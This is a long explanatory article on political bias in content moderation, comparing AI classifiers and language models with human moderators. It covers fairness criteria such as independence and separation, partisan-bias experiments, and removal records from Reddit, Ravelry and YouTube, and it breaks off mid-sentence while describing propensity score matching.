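# Political bias in AI content moderation compared with human moderators, and how to audit a model for it

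## What content moderation is and how political bias in it is defined

Content moderation is the work of deciding, under a platform's rules, whether a user's post stays up, carries a label, reaches fewer people or comes down. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act also counts demonetisation (cutting off the money a post earns) and account suspension. Volunteers and paid reviewers, helped by simple filters, long did most of this work, but AI models now do a large and growing share of it. Since moderation affects which political arguments people read, a model that favours one side could skew public debate even if nobody wrote a partisan rule.

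Critics made much the same charge against platforms before language models arrived. American conservatives in particular accused social media companies of censoring them, and a 2019 US Senate bill sought to push platforms towards politically neutral moderation by limiting their legal immunity. In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) objected that the accusers relied on anecdotes. They set out two formal definitions of bias that anyone could use to test the charge. The choice of definition matters because a moderator's decisions on the same posts can count as biased under one but not the other.

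### The path of a post

The oldest automated tools involved little judgement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known terrorist or child abuse material. Because a fingerprint either matches or doesn't, political bias can enter only through the choice of what goes on the list. Classifiers, which are models that sort previously unseen posts, leave much more room for bias. In 2017, Facebook described using AI against violent extremist content. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that AI had flagged, before any person saw it, 99 percent of the Islamic State and Al Qaida material the company removed. Platforms relied much more on automation in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of human reviewers, and by 2026 EFF was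 calling automation the norm.

On large platforms, a classifier now usually checks a post before any person does. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model on Facebook and Instagram that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system then uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. A political lean could therefore come from the model's scores or from the cut-off at which the operator, meaning the company that deploys the model and sets its rules, chooses to act. Users also report posts to moderators, though according to Meta's *Detecting violations*, the company's technology removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it.

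Meta says it has over 15,000 reviewers and that technology helps them prioritise what to review. Any comparison of human and machine bias has to account for this, because the reviewers judge posts that a model has selected. If the model sends reviewers nearly all the violations by one party's supporters but only half of those by the other's, even perfectly fair reviewers will remove a larger share of the first group's violations.

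Wikipedia's reviewers are volunteers, and Ryan McGrady, in a 2026 article republished by Techdirt, infers the strain on them from some 20 million bans. Commercial platforms pay their reviewers, often poorly. Both groups work from written rules, but conventional classifiers do not. Wisniak points out that most machine-learning moderation learns from the labels that people gave to posts while applying the policy, rather than from the policy text. If those raters consistently misread a rule in the same way, the classifier learns the misreading.

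A general language model can skip the labelling stage, because the operator can put the rule straight into the prompt. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives a task instruction, the policy and the content, and returns a probability that the content violates the policy. The sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. These details make sense for catching spammers, but biographies often name a political party, which can influence the model's decision. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in the policy's wording can also alter the decision on an unchanged post.

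How people and models should divide the work is still disputed. Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, argues that language models are most useful for telling easy cases from hard ones, explaining decisions and giving reviewers context, and that accuracy alone is a misleading measure of them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) likewise describes models as triage assistants that point a reviewer to the relevant clause of the policy. Meta has already gone further, with AI doing about half of its content review by June 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Even when models only assist, human and machine judgement are hard to separate, because a reviewer who starts from the clause a model has picked is not a fully independent check on that model.

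The last step is the appeal. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. They must also tell the user about out-of-court settlement. Under the Santa Clara Principles, a code that EFF urges companies to adopt, companies should automate the much earlier step of removal only where they have high confidence in its accuracy.

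Political bias is hard to measure from missing posts alone, because they are the combined result of a classifier, possibly a reviewer, possibly an appeal, and some users deleting their own posts. A researcher who finds a gap between left and right in the missing posts can't tell from that gap which of these caused it.

### Removals and refusals

Researchers also use "content moderation" for what chatbots themselves will and won't produce, as in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). When a chatbot declines a request to write a joke about a politician, nobody has posted anything and no third person loses an audience.

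A model's refusals to write content can follow a different pattern from its removals of users' posts. Refusals reflect the developer's policy on what its product should write, whereas removals reflect a platform's rule on what users may post, and a model can apply that rule to a crude joke it would refuse to write. If a chatbot mocks one party's leaders but declines to mock the other's, that gives some reason to suspect a political lean and to test the model as a moderator. The test is still needed because refusals, like answers to political questionnaires, are only indirect evidence about removals.

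### Independence and separation

Let M mean that the moderator removes a post, let P be the post's political side (left or right), and let J stand for the features that bear on the rule, such as whether the post contains hate speech. In the formulas below, P before a bracket is the usual sign for probability and the vertical bar reads "given". Jiang and colleagues' first criterion, independence, holds when the moderator removes posts of both sides at the same rate:

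P(M | left) = P(M | right)

Separation holds when the rates are equal among posts with the same rule-relevant features, whatever those features are:

P(M | left, J) = P(M | right, J)

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each side writes 1,000 posts, and 100 of the left's and 200 of the right's break the rule. (Swapping the sides would not change the argument.) Here J is whether a post breaks the rule. On both sides, the moderator removes 90% of the posts that break the rule and wrongly removes 2% of those that don't. These wrongful removals are false positives.

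| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 200 |
| Violations removed (90%) | 90 | 180 |
| Wrongful removals (2% of the rest) | 18 | 16 |
| All removals | 108 | 196 |
| Removal rate | 10.8% | 19.6% |

The platform removes right-wing posts at nearly twice the rate of left-wing ones, so independence fails badly, but separation holds exactly. A conservative can point to a real disparity in the bottom row, and the platform can truthfully reply that it treated every violation and every harmless post alike. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in comments under political YouTube videos.

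To satisfy independence as well, the moderator could raise removals on the left to 19.6%, or 196 posts. If its catch rate stayed the same, 90 of those would be violations, and the other 106 would have to come from the 900 left-wing posts that break no rule. The wrongful removal rate on the left would then be about 11.8%, almost six times what it was. Alternatively, the moderator could cut removals on the right to 108 posts. If it still wrongly removed 16 posts there, it would catch only 92 of the 200 violations and leave up the other 108 as missed violations, or false negatives.

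The same conflict arises with other numbers. If a share v of a side's posts break the rule, and the moderator removes a share t of those violations and a share f of the harmless posts, the removal rate for that side is tv + f(1 − v). If t and f are the same for both sides, as separation requires, the gap between the two removal rates is (t − f) times the gap in v, here 0.88 × 0.10, or 8.8 percentage points. The gap is zero only if both sides break the rule equally often or if t equals f, in which case the moderator cannot tell violations from harmless posts. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, proves the result for any yes-or-no target.

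Independence has a further weakness, which the same chapter illustrates with a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another at the same rate. A moderator would do the equivalent by applying the rule properly to left-wing posts, removing 108, and then removing 108 right-wing posts at random. The removal rates would be equal, but about 86 of the right-wing removals would be wrongful. For both reasons, separation is the better test of a moderator, though independence still has some use because auditors can start by investigating where removal rates are unequal.

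Critics of separation mainly object that an accurate model will often fail it. Suppose a model sorts posts into a risky pile, where 84% break the rule whichever side they come from, and a safe pile, where 4% do. With the same shares of violations as before, the risky pile contains 75 left-wing and 200 right-wing posts. If the operator removes that pile, it wrongly removes 32 of the right's 800 harmless posts, or 4%, and 12 of the left's 900, or 1.3%. Separation fails even though the score and the cut-off mean the same thing for both sides. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing them gives an operator a reason to improve the model. That seems right, but a failed separation test then shows that the mistakes burden one side more, which does not by itself establish that the moderator would treat two equivalent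 posts differently.

Whether a moderator looks biased also depends on what J includes. Leaving out something the rule legitimately covers can make a fair moderator look biased, while including too much can hide real bias. *Classification* warns against conditioning on the mechanism through which the discrimination works. For example, partisans sometimes flag content to help their own side, so an auditor who compares only posts with equal numbers of reports may hide the resulting bias. Adding features to J also makes it harder to find left and right posts that match on all of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore reduce J to a propensity score, the probability that a post with those features belongs to (say) the left, and compare posts with similar scores.

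### The rule, the labels and the application

Political bias can enter moderation through the rule, the labels treated as correct, or the application of the rule to particular posts, but the separation criterion tests only for bias in the application.

A rule can be biased even if it is enforced perfectly. If a platform banned a slogan that only one party's supporters use, a moderator could enforce the ban flawlessly and separation would hold, because using the slogan is now part of J. *Classification* gives a parallel from hiring, where an employer demands more education than the job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. Most real disputes are less blatant, and some are about whether a rule should exist at all, which careful enforcement can't settle. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* found that US partisans disagreed about removing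 false claims even among respondents who knew the claims were false.

Labels are harder to inspect. To compute a catch rate or a wrongful removal rate, an auditor needs to know which posts broke the rule, and in practice that means asking raters. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) reports political biases in crowd workers' judgements and preliminary evidence that pooling the judgements of dissimilar workers helps. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that satisfying separation "does no good" when the target is inadequate. Suppose that raters in the earlier example wrongly marked 50 of the right's 800 harmless posts as violations, and that a model learned to copy them perfectly. The model would pass the separation test because it makes no errors when measured against the raters' labels, even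 though under the rule as written it wrongly removes 6.25% of harmless right-wing posts and no harmless left-wing posts.

Finally, bias can arise in application, when the rule is acceptable and the labels are sound but the moderator still errs more often against one side. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports a small example. Adding a Republican topic prefix to the text raised the false positive rate by about 1.2 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, while a Democratic prefix raised it by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Both effects were tiny in GPT-4 Turbo. All three models are now old, and a single user wouldn't notice the differences, but even one percentage point would affect many posts on a platform that handles millions a day.

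### Threshold shift and directional bias

Two moderators can apply the same rule very differently without either favouring a side. A lenient one might catch 60% of violations and wrongly remove 1% of harmless posts, while a strict one might catch 95% and wrongly remove 6%. On the 2,000 posts above, the lenient moderator removes 6.9% of the left's posts and 12.8% of the right's, and the strict one removes 14.9% and 23.8%. Both satisfy separation. They differ by a threshold shift, which is a tendency to flag more or less of everything, whichever side a post targets. Directional bias means judging equivalent posts differently depending on which political side speaks or is attacked.

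People show both threshold shifts and directional bias, and Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) measured the two separately in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. They showed Americans headlines, some flattering to the respondent's party and some to the other, after telling them the headlines were false. Democrats would remove a false headline with probability 0.69 and Republicans with probability 0.34. Most of that difference was a threshold shift, which the researchers call a "preference gap". It persisted whichever party the headline helped. They call the directional part "party promotion", meaning a wish to spare falsehoods that help one's own side. It was smaller and appeared only among Democrats.

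A threshold shift can still be political. If Democrats on average want more content removed than Republicans do, a strict AI moderator has standards closer to the average Democrat's, even if it doesn't favour Democratic posts. People who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about whether this is left-wing bias, because the question is partly about the rule itself. Directional bias, such as removing an insult to one party but leaving up the same insult to the other, is easier to condemn, and hardly anyone openly defends it.

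Distinguishing general strictness from political bias requires test material that attacks both sides. If a test contains only attacks on the left, a generally strict moderator will flag many of them and may appear to be protecting the left. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, used both kinds of attack when they told models to judge as left-wing or right-wing people. They could therefore see that one smaller model merely flagged more under left-wing personas, while two larger ones protected whichever side they were playing. The auditor must also decide whether P records who is speaking or who is under attack. These usually go together, since most attacks on Republicans come from the left. But a conservative's attack on a Republican senator would be grouped with the right if P records the speaker, and with posts that mostly come from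 the left if P records the target.

In nearly all of this research, "left" and "right" mean the two main American parties or positions close to them. Appel and colleagues surveyed self-described Democrats and Republicans. Civelli and colleagues placed their personas with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views. They caution that the test uses a Western framework that may not apply elsewhere. A model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike might still favour one side in a country whose parties divide over religion, caste or language. It could also perform worse there overall, since language models moderate poorly in languages with little training data, according to Wisniak.

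## Experiments on how people's politics affect what they would remove

Experiments can show whether a person would have kept a post up if its politics had been different, which is rarely possible with a platform's records. The researcher decides which side each post takes, how rude it is and who judges it. But nearly all the participants are members of the public, mostly Americans, who have no rulebook or supervisor.

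### Deleting the other side's comments

Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues (2020), in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, asked Americans to help moderate a forum that the researchers presented as real. Two weeks earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey, the participants had stated their position on abortion (in two studies) or guns (in another). They then read 28 or 40 comments and recommended keeping or deleting each one. The researchers asked them to pick out inappropriate comments, which left much to their judgement.

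In all three studies, people deleted more of the comments that opposed their cause than of those that supported it. The gap was wider among people with strong "identity fusion", who identify with a cause so closely that a threat to it feels like a threat to themselves. The researchers measured fusion by asking, for example, how far participants felt "one with" the pro-choice or pro-life position. In the table, strongly fused people score one standard deviation above the average and weakly fused people one below.

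| Share of comments deleted (opposing / agreeable) | Abortion, 2017 (223 people) | Abortion, 2019 (540 people) | Guns, 2020 (371 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 25.6% / 20.4% | 32.4% / 20.6% | 37.0% / 27.9% |
| Strongly fused | 29.6% / 15.8% | 36.4% / 18.7% | 41.5% / 28.6% |
| Weakly fused | 20.7% / 20.4% | 29.5% / 21.3% | 35.9% / 29.5% |

In the 2017 study, strongly fused participants deleted almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of those they agreed with, while weakly fused participants deleted about 20% of both. In the two later and larger studies, weakly fused participants also favoured their own side, by about 8 and 6 percentage points, so the bias was not limited to the most committed people.

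The 2017 study is also the least reliable of the three, because the researchers had not matched the two sides' comments for offensiveness, and the pro-life comments were milder. Pro-life participants may have seemed more biased than pro-choice participants that year because the comments they disagreed with were ruder. In 2019, when the comments were matched, the two groups did not differ reliably. In the gun study, supporters of gun control favoured their own side more than supporters of gun rights did. Ashokkumar and colleagues suspect that people censor more when they feel their cause is under threat, but they did not measure threat. The three studies do not support the idea that one end of the political spectrum is generally more biased.

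The bias also affected polite comments. For the gun study, the researchers wrote a polite and an insulting version of each comment, keeping the argument the same. Participants deleted 7% of the polite comments and 58% of the offensive ones (in 2019 the figures were 6% and 47%). In all three studies, more strongly fused people favoured their own side more when judging polite comments. Each standard deviation of fusion added two or three percentage points to the gap in deletion rates between comments they opposed and comments they agreed with. That effect is small in absolute terms but large relative to a deletion rate of 6% or 7%. It is also hard to defend, because a polite argument about gun law breaks no ordinary rule, so deleting it would be a wrongful removal on most platforms.

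People also differed a lot in how strict they were overall. Those who deleted many comments they disagreed with also tended to delete many they agreed with, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.56. Individual deletion rates had standard deviations of 16 to 23 points, while the average bias was between 5 and 12 points. So on a forum like this one, a user's chance of having a comment deleted could depend more on how strict the moderator is than on whether the moderator shares the user's view on abortion.

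The evidence on banning users is weaker. In the 2019 study, 21% of participants would have banned the author of comments that opposed their views, and 15% would have banned the author of comments that matched them. Fusion did not reliably widen this gap. The gun study found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

### Disagreement about facts, about removal and about parties

A moderator who deletes more of the other side's posts may be protecting a party, or may believe those posts are false. The forum studies can't separate these explanations, but Appel and colleagues designed their experiment on false headlines to do so. They distinguish party promotion and the preference gap from a "fact gap", which arises when partisans disagree about what is true.

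The 1,120 respondents, all Democrats or Republicans, each saw two headlines in the summer of 2021. One helped the respondent's own party, usually by attacking a politician on the other side, and the other helped the opposing party. One pro-Republican headline, for example, wrongly accused Joe Biden of violating his own mask mandate hours after he signed it.

The researchers told respondents that the headlines were false in order to remove the fact gap. They measured party promotion by comparing how members of the same party treated headlines that helped their party and headlines that hurt it. They measured the preference gap by comparing Democrats with Republicans while holding constant whether the headline helped or hurt the respondent's party.

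Democrats would remove a false headline with probability 0.75 if it hurt their party and 0.64 if it helped, so their party promotion was 11 points. Republicans would remove either kind with probability 0.34. The preference gap between the parties was therefore 41 points for headlines that hurt the respondent's party and 30 points for those that helped it, roughly three to four times the Democrats' party promotion.

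The fact gap was harder to remove than the researchers had hoped. Respondents still rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and they were more likely to believe those that helped their party. Democrats believed 25% of the headlines that helped their party and 11% of those that hurt it, a fact gap of 14 points. Republicans believed 32% and 21%, a gap of 11 points.

Some of the apparent party promotion among Democrats could therefore be honest error. Appel and colleagues checked this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here belief in the headline. About 62% of the Democrats' party promotion passed through belief. The remainder, about four points, reflects a willingness to leave a falsehood up for the party's sake. The estimate assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both belief and removal, which randomising the headlines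 can't guarantee. But when the researchers looked only at respondents who accepted that the headlines were false, party promotion also shrank but did not disappear. The preference gap barely changed in either analysis.

Whether a moderator's bias comes from error or favouritism matters for judging or retraining the moderator, but much less to the person whose post is removed. A moderator who removes attacks on Democrats more readily than attacks on Republicans shows directional bias even if the cause is a sincere mistake, so the full 11 points is the relevant figure for an audit of outcomes.

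The preference gap between left and right can vary with the period and the material being judged. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech. *The polarization of literary censorship in the U.S*, which looked at children's books rather than social media posts, found conservatives more willing than liberals to endorse censorship on ideologically neutral questions. It also found that both sides were more inclined to censor books that departed from their own values.

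### Varying who speaks and who is attacked

In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary the features of a case so that they can estimate the effect of each feature separately. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) gave 2,564 Americans 16 such cases each and collected 40,845 decisions. Each case described an account that had posted false or misleading claims about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The features included the account holder's party, number of followers, any earlier offences and the harm that followed.

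Respondents were no more likely to remove posts by someone from the opposing party than by someone from their own, and neither Democrats nor Republicans were more likely to suspend an opponent's account. Changing the topic from climate change denial to Holocaust denial raised the probability of removal by 13 percentage points, severe consequences raised it by 9, and a repeated offence raised it by 4. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts regardless of these features, which fits the preference gap in the headline experiment.

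*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design for hate speech. In December 2023, during the Israel–Hamas war, the researchers asked 3,357 Americans about posts attacking Black, Jewish, Palestinian or White people. The posts ranged from criticism to incitement, and each had a Democratic or Republican author. The author's party again had no detectable effect. Participants probably noticed the party, since the researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify it and the target group after reading a sample case. But the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of about five points, so they could have missed a smaller bias.

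Democrats and Republicans also largely agreed on which hate speech most deserved removal. Both were more likely to remove attacks on Black and Jewish people than attacks on White people. They differed on speech against Palestinians, which only Democrats were more likely to remove than speech against White people. Democrats again wanted more removed overall, by roughly 10 to 20 points for most features and by 25 points for dehumanising language.

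Participants agreed more than they realised. When asked to predict what a typical member of the other party would do, Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated Democrats' willingness to remove attacks on White and Jewish people. If platform users have the same expectations, they may suspect partisan favouritism in decisions that a moderator from their own party would also have made.

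In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026), Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries the same hateful message, varying only whether it attacked the victim's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Between 69% and 74% wanted the post removed or the account suspended, depending on the target. People on the right were less likely to want this than people on the left in eight of the countries, but not in Slovakia or South Africa. Across the eight countries with a gap, the difference between the two ends of the spectrum ranged from 14 points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom. This is evidence that the left–right difference in strictness exists outside America, but the experiment did not test directional bias, because neither the attacker nor the victim had a stated political side.

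In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 German and American citizens mocked-up social media posts and found that the type and severity of the message mattered most. They also found signs of political bias among Americans, who tolerated hateful speech more when it came from their own ideological side and were more protective when their own side was the target, according to the summary by Theocharis and colleagues. The speaker's politics can therefore matter, though two larger American samples showed no such effect.

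### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments varied different things. The forum and headline studies varied which side the content took, while the conjoint studies varied whether the same false claim or insult came from a Democrat's or a Republican's account. Both sets of results can be right, because someone may delete arguments for gun control without caring whether the author is a registered Democrat.

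On three of the misinformation study's four topics, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to hold the false belief. For example, 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump. The study included no matching set of falsehoods that appealed mainly to Democrats. A Republican respondent who left an election denial post up may therefore have disliked removal in general or wanted to protect a claim that helped the party. Either motive could also explain the partisan gap that Kozyreva and colleagues found among respondents with accurate beliefs.

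The tasks differed too. Forum participants read the comments themselves and thought that their recommendations might have real effects. Respondents in the misinformation study read a summary that stated the consequences, sometimes including deaths. A party name on an account is a weak cue compared with a death toll, although party cues may matter more to coders who classify political texts. Politics has less influence on a decision when people have more information about the harm. Moderators rarely have that information, because nobody knows in advance what a post will lead to. The cases in the hate speech study stated no consequences, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

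Strength of identity probably contributed as well. Ashokkumar and colleagues chose two of the most divisive issues in American politics and excluded people with no position on abortion from those studies. The conjoint samples resembled the general population, and the researchers counted people who only leaned towards a party as its members. A few strongly fused moderators could therefore do a lot of partisan deleting on a forum even if the average citizen would do little. But strength of identity can't be the whole explanation, because weakly fused participants favoured their own side in two of the three forum studies.

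Finally, judging an attack on a group is different from judging a false claim. A reader can recognise a dehumanising insult without settling any factual dispute, and both parties disapprove of such insults. Deciding whether to remove a claim about election fraud usually means deciding whether it is true, and partisan beliefs affect that decision. Holocaust denial fits this explanation, since it was the topic on which the parties' beliefs differed least and the only one where most Republicans chose removal. The disagreement over anti-Palestinian speech suggests that consensus weakens when the attacked group is at the centre of a political dispute. The hate speech experiment by Solomon and colleagues didn't include a party or its supporters among the targets, so it didn't test how partisans would judge abuse of Democrats or Republicans.

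No experiment here varies all these factors together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The difference between content and speaker seems the most important, because the headline study used ordinary partisans and still found that Democrats responded to which side the content helped. The safest reading is that people's politics affect their overall strictness a good deal, their treatment of opposing arguments somewhat, and their treatment of opposing speakers little or inconsistently.

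### From lay participants to working moderators

These results apply more directly to some kinds of moderator than to others. The forum task is close to the work of volunteers who run a page with loose rules, and researchers can also check volunteers' behaviour against removal records from Reddit. The task is even closer to what crowd workers do. Ashokkumar and colleagues recruited their 2017 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, partly because workers there already reviewed comments for real websites.

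A search found no experiments that test working moderators, including paid reviewers at large platforms, for political bias. Appel and colleagues leave open whether individual preferences still matter in systems with thousands of moderators, many of them professionals.

The nearest evidence concerns a different bias, the tendency to believe claims simply because people have seen them before. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied this tendency in moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, and reported the results in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. Most of the moderators worked in India and the Philippines. In one experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 pandemic headlines were and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of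 the new ones. The effect was about as large as among members of the public in the same two countries.

Professional experience evidently gave these moderators no special protection against a common mental shortcut. But in a further experiment with 239 moderators, the effect on false headlines disappeared when the researchers asked them to judge how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, at the first reading. If political bias works the same way, the question reviewers have to answer may matter more than their experience. Lin and colleagues did not test political bias or removal decisions, so their result is only a reason to expect that a specific rule would help.

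There are other reasons to expect this. A forum participant who dislikes a courteous comment can call it inappropriate, whereas a reviewer with a rulebook has to find a clause that the comment breaks. Audits of reviewers' decisions should discourage them from stretching a clause to fit. The remaining bias would then be concentrated in borderline cases, such as whether an insult counts as dehumanising. Audits may miss this bias if reviewers and auditors share a political lean, and auditing enforcement does not address a preference gap built into the rule itself.

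Moderators' decisions depend on whether they work alone or in groups, as well as on their training. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes an experiment by Douglas Guilbeault and Damon Centola in which over 600 politically diverse people classified controversial content. Those who worked in groups reached near-perfect agreement, compared with 38% for those who worked alone. Experiments that test people alone may therefore overstate how much a team of reviewers would disagree. But a team can agree on a biased standard, so its consistency is not evidence that it is neutral.

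The political mix of moderators also affects how many comments each side loses. Suppose a forum assigns comments to moderators at random, and moderators on both sides delete 32.4% of opposing comments and 20.6% of those they agree with, the average rates in the 2019 abortion study. If half the moderators belong to each side, both sides lose 26.5% of their comments and the biases cancel out in the totals, although they still harm individual users. If 80% of the moderators belong to one side, that side loses about 23% of its comments and the other about 30%.

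An even mix of Democrats and Republicans works less well when only one side is biased. Such a mix of the participants in the headline experiment would remove about 55% of the falsehoods that hurt Democrats and 49% of those that hurt Republicans.

Voting may not solve the problem either. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 real comments to simulate moderation teams with different demographic mixes. Moderation eliminated 22.5% of the toxicity women perceived when men made up 10% of the team, but only 12% when men made up 90%. Similar patterns appeared when several simulated moderators voted on each comment. The study compared demographic groups rather than parties, and its judges were again lay people, but a majority vote would carry a politically lopsided team's standards into its decisions in the same way. Outsiders can seldom check for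 this because, as Chen and Lee point out, platforms rarely disclose the make-up of their moderation teams.

American results are even harder to apply to moderators who work in other countries. A reviewer in Manila may care little about either US party and so be more even-handed about abortion or guns than the participants in these experiments. But that reviewer may have strong views on Philippine politics, and none of the experiments that varied a post's political side included Philippine participants or parties.

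## Records of what human moderators and platforms removed

Platform records show what moderators and automated systems decided about real posts. But nobody assigned the politics of these posts at random, so a gap in removals between the two political sides can have causes other than the moderators' politics. Researchers have tried to separate these causes on Reddit, Ravelry, YouTube and Twitter, with mixed success.

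### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. In the first half of 2025, removal notices replaced over 204 million posts on the site, according to Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*. The original text disappears from public view, so anyone who wants to study it must have copied it beforehand. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) describes how researchers copy material from chosen subreddits as people post it, then check later what has been removed. The team recovered 263,657 removed items from 100 randomly chosen subreddits this way. The method can miss anything that software removes before researchers copy it, so it probably captures human decisions better than automated ones.

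Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, studied removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users. They estimated people's politics by using natural language processing on what they wrote and network analysis on their connections. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62, according to Çıtak (2024) in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*.

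Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. In an interview with Godfrey (2024) for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Justin Huang said that moderators on both sides did this. The study's abstract doesn't report the size of the effect, and "significantly" doesn't imply a large one. With comments from 1.2 million users, a statistical test can detect a difference too small for any user to notice.

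The researchers also used matching, which compares people who had a comment removed with similar people who did not. They found that removal had a chilling effect, with users engaging in less political speech in the same subreddit after moderators removed their comments. Removal records therefore understate how much speech a biased moderator suppresses, because they omit comments that people decided not to write.

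However, the matching supports the finding about later speech, not the one about biased removal. The main threat to the removal finding is that people who argue with a hostile crowd may be ruder than people among friends. A moderator who enforced a civility rule evenly would then remove more opposing comments without any political motive. Errors in the estimated leanings are another problem. The study was still a working paper under revision for *Management Science* in 2025, according to Justin Huang's CV.

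The result is more believable because it agrees with the later forum experiments, which controlled for offensiveness. But neither the experiments nor a significance test can show how large the bias is among real moderators.

### Perceived and measured bias on Ravelry

On Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other fibre artists, a group called Big Issues Debate argues about politics and religion. Its moderators cross out the offending part of a post but leave it legible, so researchers can still read it. Conservatives are a minority in the group, and some complained bitterly that the moderators were against them. Most users whose posts had been crossed out accepted that they had broken a rule. They mainly complained that the moderators missed the same violations by liberals.

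*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, by Shen, Yoder and colleagues, tested claims of moderation bias on 350,376 posts written by 3,320 users between 2007 and 2017. Readers could tag any post "agree" or "disagree". The researchers counted a user as holding the minority view in a thread if their posts there drew more "disagree" than "agree" tags, and as a minority-view user overall if this happened in most of their threads. To check that the tags reflected political views, the researchers asked two people to classify 40 posts as liberal or conservative. Their classifications agreed almost perfectly with the tags.

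Next, Shen and colleagues controlled for behaviour using a model that sorts sentences by what the writer is doing, such as stating a fact or telling a personal story. Lists of rude words were no use because the group allows swearing and its members quote slurs when debating them. The three kinds of sentence most associated with moderation were personal opinions, short exclamations ("le sigh") and challenges to other people's views. The researchers gave each post a risk score based on how strongly it featured any of these.

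At the same risk score, minority-view users were much more likely to have a post moderated, with an odds ratio of 5.7. The odds are the probability that a post is moderated divided by the probability that it isn't. If moderators crossed out 3 in every 1,000 posts by majority-view users, for example, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean they crossed out about 17 in every 1,000 by minority-view users. But the researchers also report a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.13, which is small by convention. They conclude that the impact of the bias is negligible and that users exaggerate it.

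Both figures can be right because moderators left nearly all posts alone, so viewpoint made little difference to most of them. But a conservative who posts often could have several times as many posts crossed out as an equally combative liberal, and would have some reason to complain. Shen and colleagues found that minority-view users posted more per person. They also took users' perceptions of bias from quoted complaints, not from a survey, so calling those perceptions "exaggerated" rests on a loose comparison of angry remarks with a statistic.

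The moderators may not have caused the gap either. They judged only posts that other users had flagged, and a conservative's rude post had far more opponents around to flag it. Even fair moderators would then cross out more conservative posts, because equally rude posts by liberals were less likely to reach them. The labels may also be flawed, because rudeness may attract "disagree" tags whatever the writer's politics, which would put some rude liberals in the minority group. The researchers could not compare the moderators' politics with the users', because the moderators did not sign their decisions and hardly ever posted opinions.

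### Vanished comments on YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) looked for bias in the moderation of 84,068 comments under 258 YouTube videos that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had assessed. The comments were collected in January 2018. The researchers checked them again in June and counted the ones that had disappeared, about 3.2%, as moderated.

The study measured the politics of each channel, not of the people commenting on it. Each channel received its website's score, based on how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared that site on Twitter. Scores ranged from −1 (only Democrats shared it) to 1 (only Republicans did). Red State Media, at 0.76, counted as right-leaning and extreme.

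Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared 79% more often than those under left-leaning ones. But they also contained more swear words, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more often false. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers used propensity score matching, which has three steps:

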